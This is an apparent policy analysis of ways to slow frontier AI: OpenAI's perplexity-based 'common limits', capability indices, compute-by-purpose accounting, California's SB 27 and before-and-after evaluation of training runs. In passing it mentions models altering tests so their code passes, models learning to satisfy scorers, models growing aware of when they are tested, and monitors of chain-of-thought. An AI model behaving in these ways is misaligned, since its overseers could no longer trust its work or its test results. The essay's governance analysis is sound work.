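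### OpenAI's figures and proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. In his view, most other techniques make use of the intelligence that pretraining produces. He therefore thinks progress in compression is the key thing to track, and that the need for shared safety measures outweighs the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

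OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own internal source code, according to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The table is based on the loss figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column, 1 divided by the perplexity, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

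| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki's range happens to include 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which is an average loss of one bit per token. There is no reason to think a model's capabilities change at this point, and the loss per token would be different if OpenAI split the same code into different tokens. Pachocki extrapolated the range from recent progress. He writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

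His central proposal is a set of "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to become less effective as models improve, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained.

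The proposal is still only an outline. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports that several people who defended it said it wasn't meant as a specific rule. The proposal also depends on someone being able to tell when the milestone has arrived. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

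Choosing the limit is no easier than choosing a compute threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator can see afterwards that a loss of 0.76 came with new mathematics, but doesn't know what would come with a loss of 0.70.

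### The acceleration in 2026

How soon a limit would start to bind depends on how fast loss is falling. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six months, compared with 2.7 and 3.6 years at the older rate.

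Loss did not fall as steadily as the first line suggests. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, roughly as much as the fitted line falls over the whole slow period. Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Part of this pattern could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts it is possible, because OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice the size of GPT-4's. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so an uncorrected comparison would make GPT-4o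 look worse than it was. That could explain some of the flat stretch, but not a steep fall that began almost two years after the switch.

Fitting two lines to a few points can also produce a false alarm. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method on simulated capability scores that contained no acceleration, and it detected one 38% of the time on average. But their test counted any doubling of the rate as an acceleration, and a sevenfold increase is much harder to produce by chance.

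If the acceleration is real, it may be a delayed gain. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with computing capacity it couldn't use before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but considers it the explanation that others must improve on and criticises METR for leaving it out.

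A more worrying explanation is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that he expects AI to contribute to them. Under gw's explanation, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas. If AI is driving the change, the curve could keep getting steeper, and companies would have less time to agree on a limit.

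More data could help separate these explanations. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Points on the old scaling curve would mean that OpenAI had mainly trained larger models, while points below it would mean better methods or data. If other companies' curves broke at the same date, an explanation specific to OpenAI would be less likely. The most direct evidence on the last explanation would be a record of how much of the research was done by AI.

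### Anthropic's objections

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which other measures would have to offset.

One drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. The two have roughly equal loss, so a loss limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. But their capability scores are 127 and 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The 22-point gap is slightly larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the scale used by Epoch AI.

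OpenAI's wider record shows the same problem. Ho and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on an earlier scale, where the best models gained about 0.55 a year. The difference equals almost two years of progress at the frontier, but OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed over that period. overfeed.news also reports OpenAI's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from extra inference compute either.

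A limit on pretraining loss doesn't cover later reinforcement learning, so in this respect it is weaker than some compute rules. California's SB 53 and the European rules both count reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, although the total doesn't measure what the model learned from it.

According to Lorica, Anthropic also objects that a limit on pretraining loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A model can learn to satisfy the scorer instead of doing the task, and a bad scorer can also make the model misaligned, as it did in OpenAI's o3-mini experiments. This training would leave the pretraining loss unchanged.

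Companies could also spend their time at the limit finding better ways to train. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although their range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. At the central rate, a developer that waited two years would have methods 36 times as efficient when the limit lifted, and could make a large jump in capability. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that if a country outside the agreement stole the accumulated methods, it could use them immediately, and the slowdown would probably end.

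### Making a model look worse

Stein-Perlman also thinks that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while doing trivial harm to the capabilities it cares about. For example, the developer of a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens could multiply every probability by 0.9 and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the vocabulary, which adds only 0.0000005 to each token. The most likely token would stay the same, but the loss would rise by about −ln(0.9), or 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.69, inside Pachocki's range, would have a measured loss of almost 0.80. Before using the model, the developer could reverse the calculation and recover the original predictions.

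An inspector with access to the model could detect a trick this crude by checking whether a simple adjustment of the probabilities makes the loss drop. It would be harder to prove that a developer had left out training text resembling the test set. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset is easy, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most other plausible measures. He agrees with Stein-Perlman that limiting only pretraining isn't enough, and would start by stopping all training until companies agree on rules.

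A compute count is more robust in this respect. A developer can misreport the number of operations, but diluting the model's output doesn't lower the electricity bill for running them.

### Comparing companies

Even honest figures aren't comparable between companies, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer. If two developers' models give the same passage the same probability, their total loss on it is the same, but the developer whose tokenizer splits the passage into more tokens will report a lower loss per token.

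| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Total loss | 800 | 800 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, A could continue training, but B would already be in breach. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word.

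The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which belongs to the text and is the same for everyone. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss per token ÷ ln 2

*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit different kinds of text, treats this conversion as a compromise. It prefers to require the same vocabulary for every model, so that perplexity can be compared directly. Companies would have to retrain their models to meet that requirement, so the conversion is more practical.

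*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer. Even untrained models that give every token the same probability get different scores, because a tokenizer that stores common words as single tokens gives ordinary text a higher probability. Scores on English text differed by 0.88 bits per byte between two tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens.

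They also prove that no measure can have three desirable properties at once when untrained models start from different predictions: only the true distribution of text gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two. Those are the right ones to keep for a limit, because a regulator wants to know how well the finished system predicts text and has no reason to separate the model's contribution from the tokenizer's.

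Their other result is a bigger problem for a limit on loss. In a set of models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, lower bits per byte hardly predicted better test scores. A perfect link would give a correlation of −1, but the strongest they found was −0.30, on a set of mathematics problems. This is partly because the loss depends on the exact wording of an answer. A model that tends to write a correct program other than the one in the answer key has a higher loss on that answer, but it still passes the coding test.

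These models differed mainly in their tokenizers, so their abilities were probably similar, which makes a weak correlation more likely. Across models of very different sizes, lower loss does go with greater capability. Bits per byte can therefore show that one company is far ahead of another, but it is a poor way to decide which of two similar models a limit should restrict.

Companies would also need to use the same text. OpenAI's private source code works for tracking its own models, but another company's training data would contain less code written in OpenAI's style or for its internal tools. Adding more code to a model's training data would probably improve its result on this test without improving its knowledge of biology. A shared set would have to cover many subjects, like the 18,523 documents in *Byte Language Models*, which include web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code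 and Wikipedia articles. An independent body would have to keep the regulatory version secret so that developers couldn't train on it or avoid training on similar text.

A broad test set would make comparison fairer but hide changes in any one subject. Suppose 1% of its tokens come from virology papers, and a model's loss on them halves from 1.6 to 0.8. The overall loss would fall by only 0.008, less than three weeks of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate.

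Mowshowitz thinks companies should publish their figures even before the figures can be compared across companies, because the change from one model to the next in a company's series is informative. Publishing them would give the public early warning of an acceleration. Such figures wouldn't be enough for a common limit, which has to mean the same thing for every company that signs.

### Building a capability index

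A capability index measures the finished model, including its reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A simple average wouldn't work because developers test their models on different benchmarks, some of them much harder than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

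expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α, the slope, sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the first and from 25% to 72% on the second. Statistical software finds the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (α) that best fit all the known scores at once. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B put all three tests on the same scale. Epoch AI then fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that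 Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026.

The index reflects progress that does not show up in pretraining loss. Ho and colleagues applied an early version to 179 models and found that the pace of improvement at the frontier almost doubled from about April 2024, rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

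An index has practical weaknesses as a limit. Developers can only score a trained model, so they can't use the index to find out in advance that a run will break the rules. Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so a very strong new model might exceed 90% on almost every benchmark and have no valid score until someone wrote harder ones. Each score has an uncertainty range, and a law would have to specify whether the middle or the top of that range counts.

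Private versions of the index make companies hard to compare again. The online notes *Epoch AI* describe one that Anthropic built using Epoch AI's method and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The choice of benchmarks determines what the score measures, and even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

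### What one score hides

The index works well as a summary because abilities usually rise together. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' single capability number explained an average of 71% of the variation in results. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software engineering test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a geography test that uses images. A regulator is most interested in such exceptions, since one unusually strong skill may make a model dangerous.

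Suppose an index contains ten benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Nine cover ordinary skills and one covers hacking. Model A scores 60% on all ten. Model B scores 56% on the nine ordinary benchmarks and 96% on hacking.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine ordinary benchmarks | 60% | 56% |
| Hacking benchmark | 60% | 96% |
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Capability index | 154 | 154 |
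| Capability from the hacking benchmark alone | 154 | 182 |

Because the ten benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, a least-squares fit gives each model the capability that matches its average score. For both models, that is 150 + ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ 0.1, or about 154. The same formula applied to the hacking result alone gives Model B 182, which is 28 points above Model A and a larger gap than the one between GPT-4o and o3. A limit of 155 would permit both models. With 41 benchmarks, a drop of less than one percentage point on each of the others would offset the same gain in hacking.

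The real index has a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI added 34 such benchmarks to build a separate cyber index, and also publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering. A limit on the cyber index would catch Model B, but someone has to decide which skills are dangerous enough to need their own index.

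### Which faults remain

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects better pretraining methods | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covers reinforcement learning | If the rule counts it | No | Yes |
| Available before training | Yes | As a forecast | No |
| Outsiders can estimate it without the model | Often | No | No |
| Shows which abilities changed | No | No | No |

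A developer can't get under a limit on loss or capability scores just by training more efficiently, so these limits avoid the problem that Anthropic's compute disclosure revealed. But both measures require access to the model and are easier to distort than a count of operations. Loss is the better basis for deciding when to pause a pretraining run, because developers can track it as they train. A capability score is better for deciding whether a finished model needs closer examination.

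Limiting pretraining loss or a capability score instead of compute leaves the fault that matters most for the content of training, which is that the measure may not distinguish between models trained to behave differently. If one copy of a model is fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests and another to comply with them, both have the same pretraining loss, because it is measured before fine-tuning. Their capability scores could also be almost equal, since benchmarks in mathematics or programming test whether a model can do a task and seldom test whether it would refuse to help with a crime.

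## Accounting for compute by purpose

A limit on training compute, loss or capability scores applies to one model at a time. But AI companies also improve their models through trial runs, data generation and AI agents that write code for their researchers. Accounting for compute by purpose means recording how much of a company's compute goes to each activity. A rule can then limit the share that goes to making models more capable.

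Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that slowing research works better than only delaying large training runs. A delay alone would let unused methods accumulate, as a limit on loss would. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a US non-profit that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it. He proposes that auditors check that a company uses its known chips as it claims and that it has no hidden ones. The second check needs the chip inventories and inspections described earlier.

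### Keeping the account

Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time, plus details that depend on the kind of work.

| Work | Who ran it | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, any jobs or agents it started in turn |
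| Customer use | Customer's account | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| The company's own use of its models | Internal account | The same, plus any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript, the work being monitored |

The links between jobs matter because agents now start much of the work. If an employee asks an agent to test a training method and the agent launches 50 jobs, an auditor who saw only the jobs might not know what they were for. The log omits transcripts that the company has promised a customer not to keep.

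The company then labels each job as capabilities work or something else, using AI for some of the sorting and people for the rest. It also converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. The conversion ratio can considerably change the share of compute counted as research. Suppose a company does its research on 40,000 H100s and serves customers on 20,000 newer chips. If a newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 40,000 of 80,000 units, or 50%. If it counts as four, research takes 40,000 of 120,000, or 33%. Both ratios could be defensible if the newer chip is twice as fast in one number format and four times as fast in another, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

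Idle chips, including spare machines, broken machines and new racks not yet in use, have their own category. A rule has to specify whether they count toward the total. If research uses 20 units out of 100 and 7 are idle, excluding the idle units raises the research share from 20% to 21.5%. If idle units are included, a company can lower its reported research share by leaving new racks unused.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish the shares every two weeks, along with their method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe about 30 randomly selected projects from outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be selected. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of the compute in that group, the chance that the sample included at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If it had mislabelled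 a fiftieth, the chance would be 45%. Both figures assume a reader could recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

An outside auditor would verify each report. Dean and Larsen would first place the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement carries more serious liability.

### Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20%

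Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with an imaginary company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
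| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to 66% before and 20% after. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to misuse classifiers and 7 to research that doesn't advance capabilities.

The effect on the speed of research depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

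software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% leaves 30% of the original research compute. If labour stayed the same, progress would continue at 0.3^0.45, or 58%, of its former rate. But labour here includes AI agents as well as people, and the agents run on the same restricted chips. If labour also fell to 30% of its former level, progress would slow to 30% of its former rate. The real effect would probably lie between these figures, since human researchers would keep working.

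Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

A company under such a cap would have strong reasons to cheat, and Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most about companies that do research on outside compute or mislabel capabilities work. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat. That estimate assumes measures well beyond the basic log, labels and outside review, so it doesn't apply to a company's first disclosures.

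If the error is six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reports 20% could actually be using 26%, which is almost a third more research compute than the cap allows. An audit with that accuracy could distinguish a company that had slowed down from one still using 66% of its compute for capabilities, but it couldn't enforce a cap to within a few points.

### The line between capabilities and safety

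Labelling is the hardest step because a lot of research makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are training stronger models, experimenting on algorithms, generating or filtering data, and using AI internally for any of these. They concede that it is hard to define the category crisply, but they think the exact line isn't important as long as a company can't gain much capability from work that falls outside it.

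Suppose a model cheats on programming tasks by altering the tests instead of fixing the code, and a safety team trains it to stop. The model becomes more trustworthy and also writes more working programs. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, all the compute for this project counts as capabilities compute.

The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested is harder to classify. Data filtering is on the list of capabilities work because companies usually filter to get a better model, but this filter removed weapons-related knowledge. An auditor would call it capabilities research if they classified work by technique, and safety research if they classified it by effect. They would need test results as well as the code to judge the effect.

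Compute used to serve customers can change category months later. A customer's programming session counts as customer use at first, but if the company later trains on the transcript, the same chip-hours have contributed to capabilities. A published share might then need correcting. If the company has promised not to keep the transcript, an auditor can't read the session, and the customer might be a start-up doing AI research that later reaches the company.

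A strict definition also has a drawback for safety, because the team working on cheating would have to compete with the company's largest training runs for the same 20% of compute, and might lose. A looser definition would protect that team but make relabelling easier.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A company would have to use a minimum share of its compute to serve customers, for example 70%, and another, for example 25%, for safety research that it publishes, including the code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check whether the company had published the work instead of judging its purpose. The company would gain little by labeling capabilities research as safety research, because its competitors could read it. Those minimums would leave at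 most 5% of compute for everything else, including training new models. Someone would also have to decide which findings were too dangerous to publish.

Compute for extra safety research can come from customers as well as from capabilities research. In one version of the economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a company that develops AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Taking compute from customers and doing much of the safety work early cuts that to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by no more than one further percentage point. These percentages depend on assumed values, since nobody has measured how much a given amount of compute improves safety. Still, they are a reason to question the imaginary company's choices, because it gives customers more than four times as much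 of the freed compute as it gives safety research.

### What automatic classification can infer

Auditors could compare a company's labels with physical measurements. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a sensing coil on an AI chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained models, ran finished ones (inference) or sat idle. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to the permitted work, which in this test was inference and idle time. The detector flagged anything that looked different, so it didn't need examples of forbidden work.

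The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method is weakest at the start, when the inspector records supposedly permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and miss it later without any sign of a problem.

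This method identifies the kind of computation, which is enough to enforce a ban on training. Checking a compute share requires knowing what the computation is for. An agent that tests a new training method and an agent that repairs a customer's website are both doing inference, and their power use may look alike. Training a misuse classifier and training a more capable model also serve different purposes, but both are training.

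The purpose of a job has to come from the logs. An AI classifier could read the job's code and datasets, follow the links to the agent that started it, and identify an experiment meant to make training more efficient. It can't determine how researchers will later use the results. A company that knew how the classifier worked could write its code and descriptions to look harmless, which is one reason to have people check a sample of jobs.

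### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic put part of such an account into practice in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that AI companies should make public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and research driven by AI used about 12%. The two figures may overlap, because AI can also do safety research.

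These are the company's own estimates for a single week, and a large training run the following week could have lowered the safety share. They are also shares of research compute, while a cap would limit research's share of all compute. If research used half of Anthropic's chips, safety would have used 3% of the total.

The imaginary company starts from a similar position. It spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 4% on other research, so other research accounts for about 6% of the two combined. After the reallocation, that share would be 37%.

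Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these measures. For now, the main comparison comes from outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch estimates the compute that five large developers use for research and for inference. These estimates could help test a claim about the overall research share, but they don't separate safety research from capabilities research.

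### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. From 1 April 2027, it would put two limits on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spend over $1 billion a year on frontier AI research.

The first is a cap on the share of compute a developer uses for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The second is a waiting period, which starts when a developer last changes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. During this period, the developer may train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it builds frontier models. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length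 of the waiting period. In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues suggested waiting perhaps nine months.

A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while a waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research, when each new model could otherwise start work on its successor immediately. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. They were responding to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who prefers restricting the internal use of new models over reallocating compute.

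Proposed California legislation would require AI developers to publish monthly reports on their models and how they divide their compute, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026). From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could set a minimum share of compute for safety or slow AI progress in other ways.

The AI Futures Project supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors. Lifland and colleagues hope it could delay dangerous AI by about a year, though they call that quite optimistic. But they have serious objections to the current text.

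Their main objection is that neither limit covers models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They think a new model below that line can probably already beat the older, larger models that would be allowed after a wait of several months. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, only partly supports this. At that rate, efficiency rises 3.8-fold in nine months, so a new model just under 10²⁵ FLOP would match a nine-month-old model of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To match a nine-month-old model of 10²⁶ FLOP, efficiency would have to rise more than twentyfold a year. The exemption is therefore most useful to developers such as Anthropic, whose older models used fairly little compute.

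The exemption could also weaken the cap if experiments on small models don't count as frontier research. Barnett's study of training improvements suggests this could matter, because researchers could have found many of those improvements with little compute.

Lifland and colleagues also object to letting each developer choose how to count its operations. The company with 40,000 H100s could report a research share of 33% instead of 50% by choosing a favourable conversion. A developer could also move research onto the type of chip that its method undercounts. Companies with many types of chip would have more opportunity to do this than companies with one.

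Independent verification would start on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. This delay is awkward for the bill's supporters at the AI Futures Project, whose median forecasts have a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027. If they are right, the regulator would have to rely on the companies' own figures during the period that matters most. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves the percentage blank.

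Start-ups create another gap. They could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any waiting period, and the work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the developer.

### Opposition and prospects

Some critics accept that AI may need to slow down. Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27, reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon distrusts the bill's caps set as a fraction of compute but supports other provisions. Shortly before the bill appeared, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice and that many proposed mechanisms were flawed. He expects governments to try pacing AI anyway and wants better mechanisms ready before they do.

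The policy group IFP puts more weight on the harms of slowing down, which could include lost economic growth and delayed cures for diseases. It would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move resources out of that research only after they cross a threshold. SB 27's cap would apply from its start date whether or not anyone had found such a risk. A conditional rule avoids unnecessary delay, but it works only if tests detect the danger in time.

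Another objection is that limits on American companies would help China. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. This is plausible for developers that copy the leaders, but less so for a country with enough chips and researchers to make its own advances.

The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, so SB 27 is far from becoming law, and its April start date would be very fast for legislation. Congress could also intervene. The draft Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws and, according to Newsweek, could conflict with some of the new California proposals.

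### Growth and intentions

Even an accurate share can mislead, because it conceals growth in the total. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Suppose a cap makes a company cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and its total compute then grows fourfold a year. In about ten months, it will be using as much compute for that research as it did before the cut. The cap still slows the research, because the company would otherwise have far more compute for it, but the amount keeps growing while the share stays at 20%.

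A company can also increase its research allowance by serving more customers, even at a loss. A second, absolute limit on the chip-hours used for research would prevent this, but legislators would have to choose the number and keep it current, as they do with a FLOP threshold.

Accounting for compute by purpose can show whether a company is moving towards or away from research on more capable models. But it tracks the company's work, which can differ from what any one model learns. An AI company would probably classify Betley and colleagues' training run on insecure code as safety research, although it made the model behave maliciously. The company could classify a run that taught a stronger model to refuse dangerous requests as capabilities research.

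Dean and Larsen's definition reduces this problem because it depends on the work's effect on capabilities instead of the researchers' intent. But a company has to label a job from its code, data and stated aim, often before anyone knows the result. An auditor would have to test the model before and after the run to check whether the label matches the effect.

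## Measuring what a training run changes in a model

Testing a model before and after a run gives a directional measure in its simplest form. For any ability or tendency, the change is

Δ = score after the run − score before the run

A limit on Δ would constrain what training does to the model, however many operations the run took, but its effectiveness would depend on the tests used to measure Δ.

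### What a rule would need

A rule has to specify the abilities and tendencies it covers, because the two need different tests. An evaluator tests for an ability, such as breaking into a computer, by trying to get the model's best performance, and for a tendency, such as misleading users, by observing what the model does without being pushed.

Each change needs to be reported as an increase or a decrease, along with its size. An increase isn't necessarily bad, because a model that finds software flaws also helps the people who repair them. Legislators still have to decide how large an increase is too large.

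A rule that limits how much a model may change needs a baseline. If each new model may score up to 10 points higher than the last, four models in a row can gain 9 points each, and the fourth will be 36 points above the starting point without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed baseline prevents this drift, as long as evaluators can still run the old model under the same conditions.

Measuring a change also requires knowing the error in each measurement. Suppose a model answers 40% of 500 questions correctly before a run and 46% of another 500 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for that six-point rise is about six points either way, so the true change could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 points. Narrowing the interval to two points either way takes about 4,800 questions before the run and another 4,800 after it. Using the same questions both times reduces the number needed, but gives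 the developer more chance to train on them.

Rare behaviour is harder to measure. A model that tells no lies in 3,000 trials could still lie about once in every 1,000, which would mean thousands of lies over millions of actions. Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

An outsider must be able to repeat the measurement, which requires access to the model and the same prompts, tools and inference compute. The measure must also remain valid if a developer trains the model to get a desired score, so a regulator needs some tests that the developer has never seen.

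### Two runs with the same compute

Suppose two developers each train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An evaluator compares each model with the same older model on four tests, where a higher score means more risk. Each measured change has a 95% interval of plus or minus three points, and a rule allows scores to rise by up to 10 points on any test.

| Test | Weight | Run A | Run B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
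| Hacking tasks completed | 0.3 | +6 | +18 | +10 |
| Novices' success in a simulated biology task with the model's help | 0.3 | +4 | −2 | +10 |
| Conversations in which the model misled its user | 0.2 | +3 | −6 | +10 |
| AI research tasks completed without help | 0.2 | +8 | +4 | +10 |
| Weighted sum | | +5.2 | +4.4 | +6 |

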